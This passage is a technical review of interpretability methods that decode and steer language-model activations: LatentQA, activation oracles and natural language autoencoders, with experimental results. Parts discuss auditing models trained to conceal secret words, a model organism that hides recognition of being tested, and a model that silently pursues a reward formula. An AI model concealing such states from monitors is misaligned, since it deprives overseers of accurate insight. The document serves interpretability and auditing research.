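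$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_H L(H)$$

After training, the target model runs with the adapter and no longer needs the decoder. The method is therefore a form of fine-tuning, with a loss that depends on the model's activations instead of the text it generates.

To make the model speak like a pirate, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run the target model on "Please speak like a pirate." and ask the decoder 15 fixed questions about the activations, such as "How will the assistant express themselves?" The decoder's answers, such as "Like a pirate", become the training targets.
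2. Run the target model on an ordinary instruction that does not mention pirates, such as a request for a recipe, and save its activations.
3. Give the decoder these activations and one of the questions. If it assigns the target answer a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6.
4. Send the gradient of this loss back through the frozen decoder and into the target model's adapter.
5. Repeat with other instructions and questions. If the probability reaches 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1.

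The decoder generates the target answers itself so that they resemble the answers it was trained on. Pan and colleagues got better results by taking activations from each of layers 0 to 15 in turn, although the decoder had been trained only on activations from layer 15. Some of the gradients therefore come from inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Bias and sentiment

Pan and colleagues tested steering on CrowS-Pairs, a dataset that pairs each sentence expressing a stereotype with a slightly altered version that doesn't. They steered the model towards being an unbiased person, then measured the average gap between the log-likelihoods it gave the two sentences, and how often it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher one. An unbiased model would have a small gap and give the stereotyped sentence the higher log-likelihood about half the time.

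The paper compares LatentQA with a short prompt and three kinds of fine-tuning. Representation engineering trains the model to imitate the effect of a steering vector, supervised fine-tuning trains it on unbiased sentences, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer unbiased sentences to biased ones.

| Method | Gap, Llama 3 | Stereotype preferred, Llama 3 | Gap, Gemma 3 | Stereotype preferred, Gemma 3 |
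|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 64.3% | 5.59 | 57.3% |
| Prompt | 3.95 | 67.9% | 8.44 | 50.8% |
| Representation engineering | 4.38 | 61.5% | 7.88 | 56.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% | 5.28 | 58.3% |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% | 5.57 | 51.2% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% | 5.07 | 47.6% |

On Llama, LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures, though its results overlap with DPO's within the reported uncertainties (±0.09 for the gap and ±1.2 points for the preference). On Gemma, it had the smallest gap, but the prompt and DPO came closer to an even split. The result is still notable because LatentQA used only ordinary instructions and a description of an unbiased persona, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO used a dataset of labelled biased and unbiased sentences similar to those in the test.

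The gap alone is an imperfect measure because an edit that made all of the model's predictions less certain could also shrink it. The share of stereotyped sentences the model prefers is less affected by this problem, and it fell by only 3.4 points on Llama.

In the sentiment experiment, the model was given the beginning of a positive or negative text and steered to continue it with the opposite sentiment. A classifier rated the continuations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For positive text, LatentQA scored 2.83, compared with 2.80 for prompting and 3.19 for representation engineering. For negative text, LatentQA had the best (lowest) score, 2.41, compared with 2.69 for prompting and 2.52 for representation engineering. Its text also had the most varied word sequences, though varied text doesn't necessarily make sense.

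DExperts, which guides generation with a pair of fine-tuned models, scored 2.43 when the goal was positive and 3.32 when it was negative. One would expect the reverse from a working method, so DExperts is not a useful baseline here. Without a score for the unsteered model, it is also hard to judge the size of any method's effect.

Pan and colleagues also steered Llama to produce text expressing love for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its answer to a question about the colour of the sky was blue, followed by praise for the bridge's orange. A steering vector made with representation engineering produced less fluent text. Pan and colleagues suggest that their decoder can handle concepts that no single direction represents. But the examples are qualitative, and a weaker steering vector might also have produced more fluent text.

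### Satisfying only the decoder

Gradient descent searches for any change that makes the decoder give the desired answer. The change it finds may not make the target model behave as intended.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, $b$, controls whether the model will speak like a pirate, while the second, $m$, records that the prompt mentioned pirates and has no effect on the output. In training, both are high when the correct answer is "Like a pirate", so the decoder might learn the score

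$$s = b + 3m$$

The gradient of this score is (1, 3). A step of length 1 in that direction changes the activation by about (0.32, 0.95) and raises the score by 3.16, but it changes $b$, the number the model uses, by only 0.32. A step of the same length along $b$ alone would affect the model about three times as much but raise the score by only 1.

LatentQA's training data could encourage such a mismatch. In the persona examples, the prompt that mentions a persona also tells the model to adopt it, and the correct answer assumes that the model follows that instruction. The decoder can therefore do well on these examples without distinguishing a mention of pirates from an intention to speak like a pirate.

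The steering results rule out the worst case, in which only the decoder's answers change. Pan and colleagues measured bias and sentiment from the model's output without using the decoder, and both changed. The adapter also has to lower the loss on many different instructions, which should make it harder to exploit quirks of a single activation. But the results don't show how much of the change in the decoder's answers carried over to behaviour. If the decoder came to describe the model as unbiased with near certainty while the model's preference for stereotypes fell by only 3.4 points, most of the optimisation may have changed only the decoder's answers.

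SelfIE's experiment with random activations addresses a related question by showing that the change in ethical preference depended on the chosen target and was not a general effect of editing the layer. SelfIE is also less exposed to this problem because its targets are activations from real runs of the model, while LatentQA's gradient can lead to activations that would never occur naturally.

Earlier research on probes faced the same problem. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) notes that gradient edits made through a probe are informative only if the probe relies on the model's own representation of the property rather than incidental clues. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues tested such edits on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the hidden verb has to agree with "boy". One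 probe guided the edit from singular to plural, and a separately trained validation probe checked whether the activation now looked plural.

Canby and colleagues call the degree to which an edit achieves the intended change its completeness, $C$. Its selectivity, $S$, is the degree to which it leaves other properties alone, such as whether "keys" is plural. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word for a probe's accuracy compared with a control task. Reliability combines the two:

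$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of about 0.64. No tested method was reliable at every layer. More reliable edits changed BERT's behaviour more, which suggests that the validation probes measured something BERT uses. Nonlinear gradient edits were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, where LatentQA also operates.

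A validation probe can share the first probe's mistakes if both are trained on data with the same accidental patterns. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on separate sentences in which the subject's grammatical number did not predict the other noun's. For LatentQA, the equivalent would be a second decoder whose training data includes conversations that mention a persona the model doesn't adopt, such as a request to summarise a pirate's diary in plain English. If steering changed the first decoder's answers but not the second's, it probably relied on the association between mentioning a persona and adopting it.

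*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate decoder by computing the gradient from the model's own output scores. To change "The key is" to "The key are", the method moves the activation in the direction that raises the score of "are" relative to "is". The paper reports higher reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. At the final layer, the direction is just the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Like an inverted lens, the method works for properties that particular words can express, so it would be hard to apply to a goal such as being unbiased.

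Steering along a direction that accurately identifies a property may still have little effect on what the model writes. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reason in vectors before switching to words. Researchers could decode the task from these vectors, but steering along the corresponding directions was 26.6 to 70.2 times weaker than in comparable models that reason in words. The two kinds of model have different weights, so the form of reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

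In LatentQA, the decoder reads activations from the user's instruction, but the adapter also alters every token the model generates afterwards, so a change in behaviour could come from activations the decoder did not read. One could test this by keeping the adapter on while the model processes the instruction and turning it off before the model starts to reply. If the model still spoke like a pirate, the edited activations from the instruction would be enough to cause the behaviour. Comparing the decoder's loss with the strength of the behaviour on each prompt would then show how well the loss predicts the size of the effect.

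## Activation oracles: how far their answers can be trusted

An edit chosen from a decoder's readout is reliable only if the readout is accurate. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., December 2025) trains decoders like LatentQA's on a wider mixture of tasks so that they can answer questions unlike those in their training. Later studies have examined how often these oracles are right and whether their answers come from the activations.

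### Training a general-purpose decoder

Like LatentQA's decoder, an activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a trained adapter, but it is trained on about a million examples. About 64,000 come from LatentQA's dataset. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, made from seven classification datasets. The other 600,000 need no labels, because the oracle receives activations from a stretch of web or chat text and predicts the tokens just before or after it. When the total was held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included this prediction task did better on most tests than one without it.

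LatentQA's decoder replaces the activations at its dummy tokens with those of the target model. When Karvonen and colleagues did this after the second layer, the activations at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. They therefore rescale the target's activation $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ and add it:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

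If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, the result is (3, 9). The result is the same if $v = (0, 200)$, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

The main tests use models that conceal information. For the Taboo test, researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without writing it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other method.

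In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, about the same as with a method designed for this purpose. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as financial advice, but did not recognise that the advice was harmful. Oracles matched or beat the best other interpretability method on all four auditing tasks, and the best other method of any kind on three.

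Fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read, because narrow training can add a similar direction to the activations on every prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained partly on ordinary chat data to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that real training changes a model in more complicated ways.

### Text inversion

An oracle could answer many questions without learning anything about the target model's processing, by reconstructing the text that produced the activations and answering from it as any language model would. Researchers call this text inversion. An oracle that does this is pointless in most practical cases, since an auditor usually has the text already. Oracles are especially prone to text inversion because more than half of their training examples ask them to recover nearby words.

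In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested LatentQA and Patchscopes for this problem on the six kinds of facts used in earlier papers. They compared both methods with Llama 3.1 8B reading the original text. They also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from layer-15 activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction.

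| Fact | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Llama with the text | Llama with rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 21% | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 41% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 73% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 32% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 28% | 41% | 43% | 42% |

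LatentQA, Llama given the original text, and Llama given the rebuilt text all average 64%. We therefore can't tell from these questions whether LatentQA's decoder does anything more than inversion, though the equal scores don't prove that it works that way.

To separate information stored in the target model from information stored in the decoder, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. When the biographical details fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA decoder identified the correct country for 72% of the people. When they shuffled the details between people, accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder's answers then matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was probably inferring them from the names.

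In the reverse test, a decoder that had learned facts about invented people was given activations from a target model that had not. Its accuracy still averaged 27% across six attributes, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

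Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles. The oracles were about 14% accurate on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and 35% accurate on Claude Haiku 3.5. The trained oracle might also be better at guessing common foods and sports, so a fairer baseline would give it activations from a model that had never learned the details. The Taboo results are stronger evidence against pure inversion, since the secret word appears nowhere in the text.

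It is less clear that oracles can read temporary states in ordinary models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B maths and logic problems in two versions, with and without a necessary fact. They inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. We would expect this result from text inversion. However, the activations at those words may not have encoded whether a fact was missing, which a probe could have checked.

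They also tested whether an oracle could tell when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. It scored an AUROC of at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe scored 0.77, but on the examples it was trained on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results to Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. In that paper's test, an oracle that was right only 50% of the time had an AUROC of 0.83, because it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. But the earlier score is also an AUROC, so a bias towards "no" cannot explain it. The difference between the two scores may come from different prompts, and the earlier test seems to have had only ten prompts of each kind.

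In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) looked for another unspoken state, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for whether the model had recognised a test. Activation oracles, linear probes and the Jacobian lens all failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations, so the problem is not specific to oracles.

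That experiment gave the oracle one activation at a time, which may understate what oracles can do. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was better than Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text, which suggests that the activations helped. But the oracle's training in answering questions might also have helped, so a text-only model with the same training would be a better comparison.

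### Vague and invented answers

Researchers can't tell what to edit from an answer that applies to almost any prompt, and an invented detail points them to the wrong edit. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49.4% of an oracle's answers about the model's reasoning were vague or generic, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

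Bauer and colleagues blame part of this on LatentQA's training data. If an answer isn't in the activations, the only way to do well on that example is to guess. They made four changes to the training of an oracle for Qwen3-8B:

- For the question data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The oracle received activations from the first part. Sonnet had to choose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.
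- For the prediction task, they used text written by the target model instead of web pages.
- They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- They doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

On AObench, the paper's own set of tests, the score above chance rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Changing only the questions raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from a single step. The vagueness score improved from 0.076 to 0.205. The later changes raised a separate hallucination score, where higher appears to mean fewer invented details, from 68.8% to 84.6%. The new questions had at first worsened this score, which the paper attributes to the oracle making more specific claims.

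Sonnet never saw the activations, so some of its questions may still be unanswerable and reward guessing. Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial. They also trained oracles on specific reasoning tasks from another study, but those oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

### Measuring confidence

One way to use an unreliable oracle is to ask it the same question several times and trust only answers that recur. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues started with 46.6% accuracy and then kept only cases where at least 80% of ten samples agreed. Accuracy on the remaining cases was 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so it discarded about three fifths of the correct answers.

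*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether such scores are calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It compares five methods on Taboo models with 20 possible secret words, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method-oracle pair.

| Method | Where the confidence comes from | Result |
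|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Probability of each word on a list of the 20 candidates | Best at separating right from wrong answers |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the same word | Best calibrated when the answer is free text |
| Answer probability | Probability of the tokens in the answer | About as well calibrated as agreement, after rescaling with labelled examples |
| Label scoring | Probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
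| Stated number | A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | No useful signal |

In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while confidence based on agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

Forced choice also improved accuracy, more than doubling it on one oracle, because it ruled out generic words such as "secret". But it requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem won't have. Agreement can be measured without a list, though this is harder when the answers are explanatory sentences rather than single words.

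High agreement between repeated samples also can't reveal an error that an oracle makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number a model was about to write, the oracle answered "10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408. Repeated sampling might have made that answer look trustworthy.

An auditor also has to choose a layer. With the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, activations from halfway through the model gave 6% accuracy, compared with 41% at three quarters of the depth. Torrielli and colleagues could choose the better layer because they knew the secret words. Karvonen and colleagues had found that the halfway point worked better on their secret-keeping models.

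### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at reading a fine-tuned model when they had trained on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. For copies trained only on a game in which they gave helpful hints, these oracles named their own model's word 35% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original Qwen did so 94% of the time. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse requests for the word.

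The information was usually present despite the low score. The oracle trained on the original model could usually find the word in the same activations, and linear probes could still detect it inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the failing oracle's fine-tuning from different ranges of layers and traced the problem to changes in its middle and later layers, where it turns the information into an answer.

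A likely reason is that the hidden word leaves a trace in almost every activation during training, while the correct answers concern other things, so ignoring the trace would help the oracle answer. If the oracle starts from the fine-tuned model's weights, it might also inherit that model's tendency to avoid writing the word.

Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model avoids the problem only if that version lacks the concept. For a tendency that emerged during pretraining, there may be no such version. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

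### Separating reading from answering

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, the user cannot tell whether the error came from decoding the activation or from reasoning about the decoded information. Two designs add an intermediate step that people can inspect.

*Predictive Concept Decoders*, by Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, splits the decoder in two. An encoder compares each activation $a$ with 32,768 learned concept directions and keeps only the 16 highest scores:

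$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big)$$

The TopK function keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two scores from (0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 2.5) gives (0, 3.1, 0, 2.5). The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns these scores back into a vector, which a language model uses to answer the question without receiving the original activation. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor the scores to a particular answer.

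Both parts first learn to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the activations on the previous 16. The language model then trains on questions about what the target assumes about a user. On questions about gender and age, which this training left out, it eventually matched a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations. But the narrow list reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

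The list provides a way to check an explanation. In one example, a model refused a harmful request, and its stated reason was the user's safety. The decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts labelled with liability were active. But an automated system generates the labels, and they may not capture what the decoder uses. In another example, the model assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which were not in the conversation.

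Unlike the tuned lens, the encoder learns to predict the actual text, so it may pick up information that the target model does not use. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match the model's own predictions and got slightly worse results.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, convert an activation to text before answering a question about it. An inverter, which isn't given the question, reconstructs a passage of up to 64 tokens from the passage's last activation. A separate model then answers the question using only the reconstruction. After ordinary training, the inverter is trained with rounds of DPO that reward reconstructions for preserving the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers.

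On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score for answers about the main idea and details from 0.458 to 0.608. The best method that answered directly scored 0.492, and an activation oracle scored 0.423. But Qwen3-32B both supplied most of the training rewards and judged these answers, so part of the gain may reflect how that model scores answers. The share of reconstructions in which repeated phrases made up at least half the text also rose from 0.6% to 28%.

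This design makes text inversion the goal. Researchers can find errors in the reconstruction by comparing it with the original passage, but an oracle's answer about a model's thoughts is much harder to check. However, training does not reward the inverter for reporting anything absent from the passage, so the method is poorly suited to finding a secret word or an unspoken suspicion.

### What a causal test would involve

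A causal test would check whether editing an activation changes the oracle's answer and the target model's behaviour in matching ways. Suppose an oracle identifies a Taboo model's secret word as "moon". A researcher could use the oracle's gradient to edit the activations until it answers "leaf", write them back into the target model and ask for a hint. If the oracle's answer was based on information the model uses, the hint should describe a leaf. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect, and a separately trained oracle should also answer "leaf" when given the edited activations.

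A predictive concept decoder could make the edit simpler. A researcher could remove the direction for liability from the target model's activations and check whether the model still refused the request.

The auditing tests in *Activation Oracles* compare answers with known secrets, but don't edit activations to see whether the target's behaviour changes as the answers would predict. The paper acknowledges that its question-and-answer format loses the ability to check hypotheses with targeted interventions. LatentQA's steering experiments did pass a decoder's gradient into the target model, but they tested whether behaviour moved in a desired direction, not whether a particular answer was correct.

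Jakkli and colleagues come closer with two experiments that change the target's state and check whether the oracle's answer changes too. In 15 cases, they edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, without changing the words at the oracle's position. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before that position, so text inversion could explain all 8 successes.

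In the other experiment, the researchers added a steering vector for pirates to the target model's activations. At a strength of 0.15, the model's reply looked almost normal, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described thoughts of the sea and a mischievous mood. At 0.5, the model wrote like a pirate. The oracle had detected a direction that can control the model's behaviour at a strength too low for the effect to be obvious in the text. The researchers tested only one concept and chose the vector themselves. They did not run the reverse test, in which an oracle's answer determines the edit.

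## Natural language autoencoders: steering by editing an explanation

An activation oracle turns activations into text but can't turn text back into activations. To act on one of its answers, a researcher has to find a matching edit to the activation some other way, such as by following the decoder's gradient. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation in text and a second model to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A researcher can therefore change a few words of the description and use the second model to turn that change into an edit to the activation.

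Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They call the first model the activation verbalizer, the second the activation reconstructor, and the text passed between them an explanation. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a very similar pair of models, which he described in March 2026 and called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The two methods differ mainly in their preparatory training. According to Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chalnev's verbalizer was first trained on LatentQA-style questions and on predicting nearby tokens, while Anthropic's was first trained on summaries.

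### The round trip

Both models begin as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

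Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation $h$ to length 1, so the NLA has to reproduce its direction but not its length. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

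### Warm start, two updates and a penalty

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and wrote a summary of the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

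Opus had no access to the activations, so the verbalizer at first learns to write Opus's guesses about what they contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The main stage needs no summaries. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns every explanation into a vector, which gives a squared error.
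3. A regression update changes the reconstructor's parameters to reduce that error.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes explanations with a low error more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples words, and a gradient cannot pass back through the sampling. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares explanations of the same activation with each other. If four explanations have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

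Nothing in the squared error rewards readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose. The training objective therefore also includes a penalty for drifting away from the warm-started verbalizer. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

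where $z$ is the explanation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The warm-started verbalizer would almost never write a string of nonsense tokens, so a verbalizer that adopted such strings would incur a large penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, who trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, set $\beta$ to 0.01.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. However, a trained NLA can be used on more than one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of FVE when an NLA is applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of its target.

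### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a request for a rhyming couplet, Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break between the two lines, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this plan affected the rhyme by editing the explanation:

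1. They took the explanation of the activation at the line break, which described a comic verse about an animal.
2. They changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", every "habit" to "house" and every "carrot" to "cheese", and left the rest alone.
3. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, which gave the vectors $\tilde h_{\text{orig}}$ and $\tilde h_{\text{edit}}$.
4. They subtracted the first from the second to get the edit direction, $\Delta = \tilde h_{\text{edit}} - \tilde h_{\text{orig}}$.
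5. They rescaled this difference and added it to the model's real activation, at the line break only and at the layer the NLA reads:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues rescale activations in the same way before adding them inside an oracle. When steering with an edited explanation, however, the researcher also chooses a strength, $\alpha$, and the wording of the edit determines only the direction of the change.

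Subtracting also reduces the harm from imperfect reconstruction. Both versions of the explanation contain the same unedited sentences, including any invented ones, so much of the error from those sentences should cancel.

In one edited run, the couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the text was odd. For example, one line ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

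Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly. A second experiment somewhat supports the first reason. They replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length, instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer in which earlier research had located the planning.

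The rhyme test is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit made the model lose the rhyme rather than plan a new one. By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "fight" for "light" with the Jacobian lens, the new word still rhymed with "night". The edited explanation also contained the words being tested for, so the vector might simply have promoted "mouse", as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

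### Changing which answer the model expects to be rewarded

The second intervention avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations did mention the reward, most clearly at the token that closed the formula.

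Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled five explanations at that token and changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, so that even numbers were penalised. They averaged the five difference vectors and added the result at the same token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd answers much more often than with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't name any new number, so it could not have worked by promoting a word from the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief the model uses when choosing its answer.

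Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that something at that token affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

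The edit may have only weakened the information about the reward, without making the model expect a penalty. That would also produce odd numbers, because the user asked for an odd number and the model gives one by default. The random-vector control does not rule this out, since a random vector is unlikely to remove that information. Deleting the mentions of reward from the explanation, instead of reversing them, would be a more informative comparison.

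The behaviour was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Edits with more controls

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested edits on a larger scale, with an NLA he trained for the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. While solving maths problems, this model often stops to question its own work, typically in a paragraph that starts with a word such as "Wait". The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what text comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed sentence that predicted either doubt or a continuation of the solution. He then added the resulting vector once, at a paragraph break, with a strength of 0.25. These are the shares of cases in which the next paragraph began with doubt:

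| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its text described, while the opposite edit and the random vector did not. The effects were moderate, since the model still expressed doubt in about three quarters of the cases where the edit was meant to prevent it. At higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so stronger edits would not have made a cleaner test.

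Vitenko then averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in a single solution and added the average as a direction at paragraph breaks in new problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% less and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Random directions of the same size did not shorten the output on the sets where he tried them. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, and the model switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

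Vitenko compared this direction with one computed without an NLA, as the difference between average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait" paragraphs. On 997 easy GSM8K questions, the NLA direction reduced output by 42.9% and the other by 26.8%, but the NLA direction lowered accuracy slightly more (0.8 points compared with 0.3). He tuned the strength and starting point separately for each direction, and the two ended up with different settings. In an earlier test at equal strength, both removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but the NLA direction shortened the median reasoning twice as much.

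The NLA steered well even though it reconstructed these activations poorly, with an FVE of only 0.30 on reasoning compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. An edit only needs the difference between two reconstructions to point in a useful direction, which can happen even when neither reconstruction is accurate.

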